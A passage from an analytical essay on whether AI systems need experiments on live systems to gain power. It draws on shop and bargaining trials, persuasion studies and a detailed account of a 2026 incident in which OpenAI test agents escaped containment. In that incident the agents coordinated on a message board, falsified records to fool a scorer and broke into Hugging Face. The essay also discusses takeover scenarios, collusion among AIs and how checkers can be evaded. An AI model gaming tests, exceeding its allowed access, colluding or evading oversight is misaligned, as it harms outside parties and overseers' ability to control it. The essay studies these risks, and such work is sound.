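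But Patel thinks that today's systems mainly lack a way of learning, whereas Reed thinks they lack data. People can pick up a new job from a little practice and a few comments from colleagues. Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and who was told by an AI researcher that this would be easy to train for. Patel replies that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job includes hundreds of such tasks, so training a system for each one would never be worthwhile. If he is right, a better method of learning would remove most of the obstacle, and an AI would need only modest experience in each workplace. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a method without wide deployment.

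The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a more conservative conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and firms must introduce AI cautiously wherever mistakes are dangerous. Like Reed, they think developers learn much of what they need from use. But they expect slow adoption to limit the effects of already capable AI systems, and they expect people to stay in control. Reed, by contrast, thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in 50 years.

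Patel rejects slow adoption as an explanation for the limited use of AI so far. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately. Patel argues that an equally capable AI would fit in even faster because it could read a company's files in minutes. This is a good reply where firms can hire whom they like, but it works less well in medicine or aviation, where even a very capable newcomer needs a licence.

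### A shop run by an AI

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase. According to Anthropic, the model quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. An employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The model agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

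The model had presumably read a great deal about profit margins, so its failure fits Reed's distinction between describing a task and doing it. The second phase fits less well, since Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although nobody had trained a model to run a shop. Anthropic had switched to newer models, added a tool that showed what each item had cost, and instructed the AI to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts. These changes happened at around the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But the experience behind the new instructions came from one shop, and people rather than the model turned most of it into rules.

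The shopkeeper improved much less at dealing with people who wanted to exploit it. When staff lost interest in discounts, they tried other tricks. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the AI agreed until another pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. The law was in existing data, so the AI only needed to look it up. Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system in their office. Futurism reports that the AI started there with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

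Andon Labs also tests shopkeeping in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year and is scored on its average result across five such runs. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, based on lessons from real deployments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

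None of these models needed real customers to discover price-fixing or undercutting. But their balances measure only how well they sold to customers that Andon Labs had programmed, and Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far". The benchmark's history suggests a compromise that Reed does not consider. Developers can run a few real shops to learn what a simulation leaves out, improve the simulation, and then have models practise in it as often as they like. This would still require deployment, but much less than Reed has in mind.

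### Bargaining after a ten-minute interview

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tests the claim about preferences more directly. In December 2025 Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they might sell or buy and at what prices. Each employee then had an AI agent with $100 to spend, and the agents bargained with each other for a week without consulting anyone. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods. The average fairness rating was close to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides. In a survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

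The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, yet the agents learned enough from them about people's preferences to make acceptable trades without first watching those people buy and sell. Interviews still collect new data from people, but they take far less effort than deployment throughout the economy. They also missed things. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The interview had apparently revealed his taste in snowboards but not that he had no use for a second.

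Prices are closer to what Reed has in mind. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, and in two of the runs it assigned some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. An AI could not have predicted the price from any record of the two people's preferences, because it depended partly on which model did the bargaining.

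On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. The generally more capable model was better at bargaining, which is some evidence against Reed's view that each skill needs its own practice. However, the two models may also have differed in how much bargaining they had seen in training. The participants were colleagues trading things they could easily do without, and larger stakes might have led to the kind of exploitation that ruined the shop.

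### Persuasion

Persuasion is probably the best test of how much practice with real people a skill requires, because a persuader's success depends entirely on how others react. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with the control group.

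| Persuader | Relevant practice | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Average of 8.9 years of competition, 5 conversations | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 25 conversations, some with the AI | 9.7 |
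| AI limited to human speed and length | Instructions only | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | Instructions only | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models were ordinary commercial models instructed to persuade by giving information. Even among the human groups, experience with the public does not explain the results well. The canvassers had by far the most experience, yet they did slightly worse than people who had been through a three-week online tournament. Much of the canvassers' experience may have helped little with written arguments about policy.

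A fourth experiment tested the canvassers at their own job. Their firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and they asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to that charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, while the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage over the debaters to the amount of information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. It had learned these claims mostly from text. The instruction to rely on information did come from experiments on people, but the researchers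 took it from an earlier study that Hackenburg had led, so the AI did not have to repeat those experiments.

This is strong evidence against the first premise as a general rule, but shifting average opinion by a few points is much weaker than controlling a particular person. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they considered small gifts to charity a poor test of this because people often give willingly. The new results do not refute that prediction. A plan that depended on persuading a particular guard to open a door would still need information about that guard.

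### Learning after release and pooling experience

An AI may not need to master every skill before it leaves the data centre if it can learn quickly afterwards. Reed considers this objection but argues that researchers could not develop an excellent method of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. He says human learning evolved in response to such a range. But people can learn to use spreadsheets, which did not exist when human learning evolved. A method of learning can work on tasks very different from those that shaped it, and an AI company already has games, mathematics, programming and many simulated environments to test it on.

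The models of 2025 did not yet have such a method, as the shop showed when Claude repeated a mistake it had just admitted. Experts disagree about how soon this will change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in August 2025 that *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, may be easier than it seems. It also quotes his colleague Sholto Douglas, who predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In December 2025 Patel thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still described it as yet to come. He compares the present method, in which one session leaves written notes for the next, to a line of saxophone beginners who each play once and pass on their notes. None of them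 can play well at the first attempt, however good the notes become.

If continual learning does work, an AI will be able to combine what its many copies learn, an advantage no human learner has. Suppose an unusual problem arises in one insurance claim out of 10,000. A person who handles five claims a day, 250 days a year, will meet it about once in eight years. If 10,000 copies of an AI handle five claims each per day, they will meet it about five times on the first day, and every copy could handle it by the second day. Patel expects diminishing returns, however, with the first thousand copies learning far more than the next thousand. He also notes that merging what different copies have learned into one model may be harder than updating each copy separately.

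Pooling data from many copies lets an AI observe rare events more often, but it doesn't shorten the wait for slow ones. To learn whether a customer will renew a contract after a year, 10,000 copies have to wait a year, just as one would. When many copies act alike, they may also change the behaviour they are trying to learn about, as when a navigation app sends all its drivers to the same bridge and causes a traffic jam.

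### Deployment at its present scale

Reed presents the need for deployment as good news because it would slow the arrival of superintelligence, but much of the deployment has already happened. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each user has only one conversation a week, together they have as many conversations in a week as 120,000 of the canvassers have had in their whole careers. Meeting Reed's condition may therefore require no delay beyond what commercial use already involves.

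Companies might release new models sooner if they need deployment to improve them. Patel points out that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 but did not release it publicly until June. If models learned mainly from use, those four months would have given competitors a chance to catch up. He expects companies to charge customers less if they let models train on their work, and perhaps to deny their best models to those who refuse.

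An AI probably learns less from its users than their number would suggest. Someone who asks for help with a difficult negotiation usually ends the conversation before the negotiation begins, so the AI never finds out whether its advice worked. Many firms also will not share their records. AI agents that do a whole job can observe more of the results, so a thousand agents that negotiate contracts from start to finish might provide more useful data than a million requests for advice.

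Ordinary use also reveals much more about some facts than others. An AI that handles millions of sales will learn how customers respond to prices, delays and apologies. It will learn much less about how a government would respond to an ultimatum from an AI, because its customers have no reason to ask it to issue one.

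## Whether experiments on live systems give others time to respond

Step 4 of the argument from experiment is that experiments on adaptive actors take time and can be noticed, so others can respond. For this to work, someone has to notice the act, trace it to an AI system, understand what the system is trying to achieve, and respond before it has what it needs.

Suppose a man pays at a café with a slightly different forged banknote each day to find out which ones pass. The owner may notice the forgeries if she checks her takings closely. She then has to work out which customer brought them, and whether he is testing forgeries or passing on bad change by accident. She responds in time if she warns the bank before he prints the best version in large numbers. Sometimes she can stop him without tracing the notes or understanding his purpose. A machine at the till that rejects bad notes would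 do this even if nobody ever learned who he was.

The more tests an agent runs, the likelier it is that somebody notices. If each test has an independent probability q of attracting attention, the probability that n tests all escape notice is

(1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, an agent has about an even chance of getting through 70 tests unnoticed, but less than one chance in a thousand of getting through 700. Sharing the tests among many agents saves time without reducing n, so others have just as many chances to notice but less time to respond. An agent that can learn what it needs from a few well-chosen tests is much more likely to keep them secret. Noticing is also only the first step in a warning, and it may not stop the tests. In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI noticed more than once what their agents were doing, and the agents carried on.

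### What the agents were testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents away from the Internet and from each other. The agents got past both limits, and many of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

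METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days investigating at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

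Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40% of the tasks the specified flaw does not allow an attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they spent much of the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR thinks this was also the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, OpenAI first said the agents had gone there to look for the answers.

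The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any check of that kind, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. What they had read did not apply to the version OpenAI was running, and they could not have learned this by rereading it. Submitting a flag would have tested it directly, but an agent stops running once it submits and cannot report back. Some agents partly solved this by arranging for information about the scoring to reach the others after they themselves had stopped.

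### How they divided the trials

The agents wrote to each other on what METR calls a message board. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent joined and became the main coordinator. It saw that many agents were duplicating each other's work and assigned them to different approaches. Some tried to alter the program they were supposed to attack so that an impossible task became possible, others tried to falsify the records of their own work, and others tried to interfere with the scoring. METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. The agents also adopted signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid spoiling each other's trials, though they still sometimes conflicted.

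Some trials could ruin the agent that ran them. For example, an agent might disable its own target program to find out whether an altered version would replace it. If the replacement failed, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail its task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs, and the other agents learned from the results.

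In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that tests an unforgiving opponent bears the resulting loss itself. Here, one agent bore the loss and hundreds received the information. Such a group can benefit from trials that a lone agent would avoid, whether or not the group counts as a single actor.

In the trials, the agents built altered versions of many target programs, extracted some information about the scorer, and learned to falsify parts of their own records. METR found clear evidence of such falsification in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of it in small and fairly obvious tests. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way past the check they imagined.

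The investigators disclose several limits of this account. OpenAI set the scope, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June but virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the text notes any omission important to its conclusions. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

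Most transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These copies made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators warn that the copies may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and they cannot rule out that the copies lied. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

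### Who noticed, and what they understood

The first warning signs appeared two months before the attack. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the Internet without permission.

On 26 June AI agents took control of a shared service inside OpenAI. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents running ExploitGym. The staff on call did not grasp how serious it was and advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

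The agents' activity then overloaded the service, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. Staff cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages. Many were copies of a model that had been in training since 11 June with access to messages from earlier agents (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI had responded to the intrusion but had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for each other. It says the leaders responsible for handling such incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

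Hugging Face responded better with less information. The break-in started on Saturday 11 July, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Monitoring software that uses language models flagged the intrusion, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but that the company did not know which model was involved. Hugging Face also improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

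OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in this description. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate an intrusion into its own systems, and they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled some of them while responding to the attack. Nobody knew that this was a single incident until the companies compared Hugging Face's record of the attack with OpenAI's record of what its agents did.

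Hugging Face took two days to end the attack, which may make its defence look more effective than it was. METR found that a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator that it could identify, had stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, but it does not know why. The remaining agents were also losing interest, because they had found little that would help them fool the scorer. If the runs had continued, the attack might have been much harder to stop.

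Understanding the agents' aims took longest. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable means to solve hard tasks. The finding that the agents had mainly wanted to learn about the scorer appeared on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in began. The investigators had to revise their report substantially after each return visit to OpenAI.

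AI can also speed up this work. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours rather than days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. A defender without such a model ready would have lost more time.

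### Delays in other cases

The table lists the events at OpenAI and Hugging Face alongside other cases from 2026. Medicare is the American public health insurance programme, mainly for older people, and Gemini is Google's family of models.

| Act | Began | First noticed | Public | Delay from act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages in OpenAI's training runs | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August | 85 days |
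| Agents take control of a shared service at OpenAI | 26 June | 27 June | 5 August | 40 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | 16 July (OpenAI named on 21 July) | 5 days |
| AI activity on the Medicare portal | June | By September | September | About 3 months |
| Gemini enters the systems of three companies | May | By September | September | About 4 months |
| An OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

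The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face much sooner than it learned of the two earlier events, which took place inside OpenAI. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, had customers to warn and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish. This gives some support to step 4, since an experiment on an outside organisation gives at least one more party a reason to warn others.

The UK's AI Security Institute describes 122 test runs, during which a software maintainer refused malicious code. The case shows that a defence can work without a full warning, since a maintainer can refuse such code without knowing that an AI is involved or what its goal is. Many ordinary precautions work the same way, and they leave an attacker no time to act between when defenders notice something and when they understand it. But if the maintainer gives the matter no further thought, nobody else is warned.

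The table leaves out all the cases that went unnoticed and many that were noticed. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that, according to the complaint, the company had made only 27 of these incidents public by then. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control need not involve a successful attack. If the figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the cases it had counted.

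The delays in the table are also probably shorter than is typical. The table can include an act from August 2026 that came to light in five days, but not yet one that takes a year. Conspicuous acts are overrepresented because they are more likely to be noticed. Nobody can calculate from these cases how often an AI's experiment on a live system goes unnoticed.

### What people did about it

OpenAI began to shut down the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had stopped nearly all work that used the family of research models behind the attack, and it shut down one remaining version on 29 July. It also stopped all training of the main model involved and of models derived from it. In August it paused part of its training of new models for two weeks. Axios reported on 26 August that OpenAI was still holding back some work and had delayed the release of its next major model, Astra. OpenAI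 began releasing Astra on 3 September.

The defences had improved by 20 September, when an agent got past its limits during a training run and contacted a chatbot outside OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but had no automatic way to stop the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. The comparable delays in May and June had been weeks, but two hours is still a long time compared with the 13 hours in which the agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems.

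OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. At the end of September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a large change from three months earlier, when staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

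Outside pressure was slower and weaker. In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Major AI companies later signed a nonbinding agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly. California is suing for a court order to end the alleged practices and for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. Those penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted very many violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

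OpenAI lost weeks or months of work on particular models because of these responses. They came in time to prevent whatever the shelved model might have done, but most of the responses to the Hugging Face attack came after the agents had stopped. That delay was acceptable because the agents were trying to pass a test and the damage was limited. A two-month response would be too slow to stop an agent that could do irreversible harm within a week of its last experiment.

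### A warning shot or a failed test

Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives a much more alarming personal assessment. Six months earlier, the known cases of cheating had mostly involved single agents that edited a test or opened an answer file. The July incident seems to her more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. In her scenario, agents secretly keep copies of themselves running at the company, bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents gain control of the company and the AI systems it builds next, which governments and armed forces may by then depend on. She expects leading agents to be able to carry out the first stage within about six months. She also fears that the incident could be the last clear warning, because later groups may hide better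 and companies may cover up the problem instead of fixing it.

Her estimate extrapolates from a single jump in six months, and there is no agreed scale for measuring "half of the way" to a takeover. The later stages also require people to keep supplying the agents with computing power and authority for a long time without discovering them. OpenAI's failures in May and June make this more plausible, though its pauses in the autumn are evidence against it.

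Others see the break-in mainly as the result of a badly run test. Tom's Hardware quotes the security specialist Jake Williams, who called it a control failure because OpenAI had not fully contained the models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was foreseeable once OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said in November that he thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is close to zero. Exame points out that this is a personal opinion, which no measurement from the incident supports.

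The circumstances explain much of what the agents did. OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and trained the main model to persist and to work in groups. Axios reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by forbidden means. Cheating under these conditions does not require a drive for power, or any goal beyond a passing score. METR did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do more serious harm in other circumstances, so its report cannot settle the question.

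Still, the agents did more than they needed to do to pass. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical but joined anyway, and many helped with work that could not improve their own scores. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that AI systems have cheated on tests for years and have recently become very good at hacking, which makes the outcome unsurprising, but rejects descriptions of it as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue. The incident can be a warning even if it was a foreseeable accident. If ordinary training produces agents that break into other companies to pass a test, their developers have a serious problem even if none of the agents is planning a bid for power.

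For step 4, the incident is better evidence about people than about AI motives. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June did not know what the agents wanted, so they might have made the same decision about agents with a more dangerous aim. Such agents would also have tried harder to hide. In the cases METR examined, the agents falsified their records to deceive the automated scorer but showed no sign of trying to deceive people. They left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI could read them and overloaded a service that OpenAI's staff relied on.

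However, agents that wanted to avoid notice could not have recruited hundreds of others within days, or run so many trials at once on systems that people were monitoring. They would have had to test less, test more slowly, or act on what they already knew.

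## When many AI systems count as one actor

A single optimiser can be a group of AI systems acting as one, so the 1,200 agents that found each other in OpenAI's test were not necessarily 1,200 actors. The argument from experiment assumes that an AI seeking power would have to deal with other AIs as well as with people. If those AIs all acted as one with it, they would not compete with it or report it, leaving only people to respond, and it would have little need to experiment on them.

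### Three tests of unity

Unity is a matter of degree, and three tests help to judge it. The members of a group *share goals* if they would rank the possible outcomes in the same order. They *share information* if whatever one member learns soon reaches the others that need it. There is *no gain from defecting* if no member could get an outcome it prefers by abandoning the joint plan.

Two copies of a model can have identical instructions and still have conflicting goals. If both are told to get the best price for their client, and one client is selling a car to the other, any gain for one copy is a loss for the other. Members of a group can also share goals without sharing information, like two rescue teams that search the same valley because their radios have failed.

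Goals do not have to match completely. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier also values the other's points, at a fraction w of its own. Against a player who cooperates, cooperating (3 points each) is worth 3 + 3w, and defecting (5 points for the defector and 0 for the other) is worth 5. Defecting therefore brings no gain once w reaches 2/3.

Even players who care nothing for each other may have no reason to defect if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that if one player defects, the other defects in every later round. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) points on average, and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Defecting therefore gains a player nothing if δ is at least 1/2. A cartel of selfish firms can hold together for this reason, even though its members prefer different outcomes.

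### Copies, relatives and rivals

In a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, Donald Hobson listed nine degrees of relatedness between two AIs, from exact copies with the same memories, through networks that share a common ancestor in training, to networks with different designs. Hobson doubted that any sharp line separates one AI from several, and compared the problem to deciding which icy lumps in the solar system are planets.

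Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and tendencies, but one copy has no access to what another has learned since training unless something connects them. Their instructions and how their developer scores them largely determine whether they share goals. Some of OpenAI's agents ruined their own runs so that others could learn from the result, which suggests that copies can sometimes pass up a gain from defecting. Copies that bargain for different clients have more reason to defect.

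Different models from one developer usually share much of their training, and the developer can give them a common memory or keep them apart. Their goals may still differ, so an older model that helped a newer one gain influence would have to rely on the newer one having the same goals. The older model might find this as hard to check as the developer does.

Models from rival developers learn from much of the same public text, so they may respond to a situation in similar ways. But they work for competing companies and customers, and normally cannot see each other's instructions. They often have a lot to gain from defecting, as when GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had proposed in the vending competition.

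Hobson also suggested a physical test in which someone cuts every cable between two sets of computers. If both sets go on pursuing goals, they were two AIs. This result shows that the two sets could act separately, but not that they would do so while connected. Two loyal copies on different continents would count as two AIs, yet an opponent might have to treat them as one.

### Ngo on collectives

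Ngo expects developers who have built one generally capable AI to make many copies of it to get more work done, and to let the copies share what they learn. The group could then be far more capable than any single copy. He compares the group to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. Humans were able to take over the world because millions of them built on each other's knowledge, though no single human was intelligent enough to do it alone.

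Such a collective could be powerful without one overall plan. It might have the abilities Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect of a single optimiser even if its members still disagreed, as people do. In the comments, Ngo said the main arguments for danger depend on properties such as agency and unbounded goals, so an arrangement that reduced these should be safer, other things being equal. The researcher Wei Dai replied that a bad outcome could happen in many separate ways, and that most kinds of general AI would probably be unsafe even if they were not very agent-like.

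Wei Dai also thinks that AI will greatly increase the advantages of size. Large organisations lose much of their effort because members have different aims and have to check on each other. AIs with the same aims would avoid this loss, so an organisation might do best to give one AI all its resources. Ngo answered that differences in intelligence between AIs would probably matter more than the effort lost to coordination. He also expected people to object to trusting one AI with everything, and pointed out that if all the AIs obeyed one person, that person would be a dictator.

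These are good objections to a deliberate decision to hand over power. They are weaker if millions of customers each choose the cheapest good model, because much of an economy could come to depend on copies of one system without anyone deciding that it should.

### Drexler on bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that superintelligence has to be a mind. He argues that theorists borrowed the idea of a rational agent from idealised models of human decision makers, and he thinks AI research is more likely to produce a large collection of services. According to Lee's (2021) summary in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, each service produces a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. A service that designs a bridge, for example, would deliver the design and stop. Together the services could do everything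 people want from a general AI, including the research to improve the services themselves.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson reads this as an argument that tasks are not "lumpy". If most work divides into small pieces, it doesn't require a few large agents, and such agents are less likely to end up in control.

Drexler also argues that people could prevent very intelligent AIs from colluding without limiting their intelligence. Developers could ask the same question of systems with different training and information, prevent them from passing messages or remembering earlier rounds, and reward them for exposing each other's errors. To deceive people, the systems would all have to follow a conspiracy they had no chance to arrange and no way to enforce.

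Suppose an AI proposes a design with a hidden flaw and ten others check it. If each checker independently has a 20% chance of reporting the flaw, the chance that all ten stay silent is about 11%. With twenty checkers, it falls to about 1%. But if the checkers are copies that always reach the same decision, ten are no better than one, and the flaw goes unreported 80% of the time. Adding checkers therefore helps only if there are real differences between them.

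This approach also depends on someone keeping the systems separate, which costs money, while customers want agents that remember, keep working and talk to each other. Some services may also need to understand the world so broadly that each would itself be a general AI, with the usual risks. A debate between two AIs is harder to protect from collusion than a large and varied group, because a single tacit agreement is enough to spoil it.

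### Yudkowsky on deals between superintelligences

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines humanity alongside 20 superintelligences with different goals. He expects the superintelligences to cooperate with each other but not with people, because they could reason reliably about each other's code and people could not. He thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, so setting them against each other would stop working.

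In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, showed how reading code can produce cooperation, using a program called FairBot that plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate too. A program that always defects cannot exploit FairBot, because no such proof exists.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of P, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. The FairBots can therefore prove that *if* P is provable, P is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. Each FairBot thus finds a proof of P and cooperates. Neither is designed to increase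 the other's points, but if one's code were changed to make it defect, the other would no longer cooperate.

Unlike a short program, a real AI model is a network of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove how it will behave in an important negotiation. An AI would also have to confirm that the network it had examined was the one its partner was running. Yudkowsky allows for agents that reason about probabilities rather than proofs, and a very reliable prediction might be enough. The 20 would still have to agree on how to divide their gains, and each might prefer a different division.

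People might also keep a place in such a deal while they controlled the electricity and the chips, or if an AI they trusted negotiated for them, though Yudkowsky doubts they would have such an AI. His claim about coordination concerns superintelligences, so the failures of present systems cannot refute it, but they can show whether much less capable AIs already coordinate well.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

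Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports several experiments on this. In one, researchers asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions. The agents could talk on a shared forum, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, the researchers had other agents search independently, each in an assigned part of the code.

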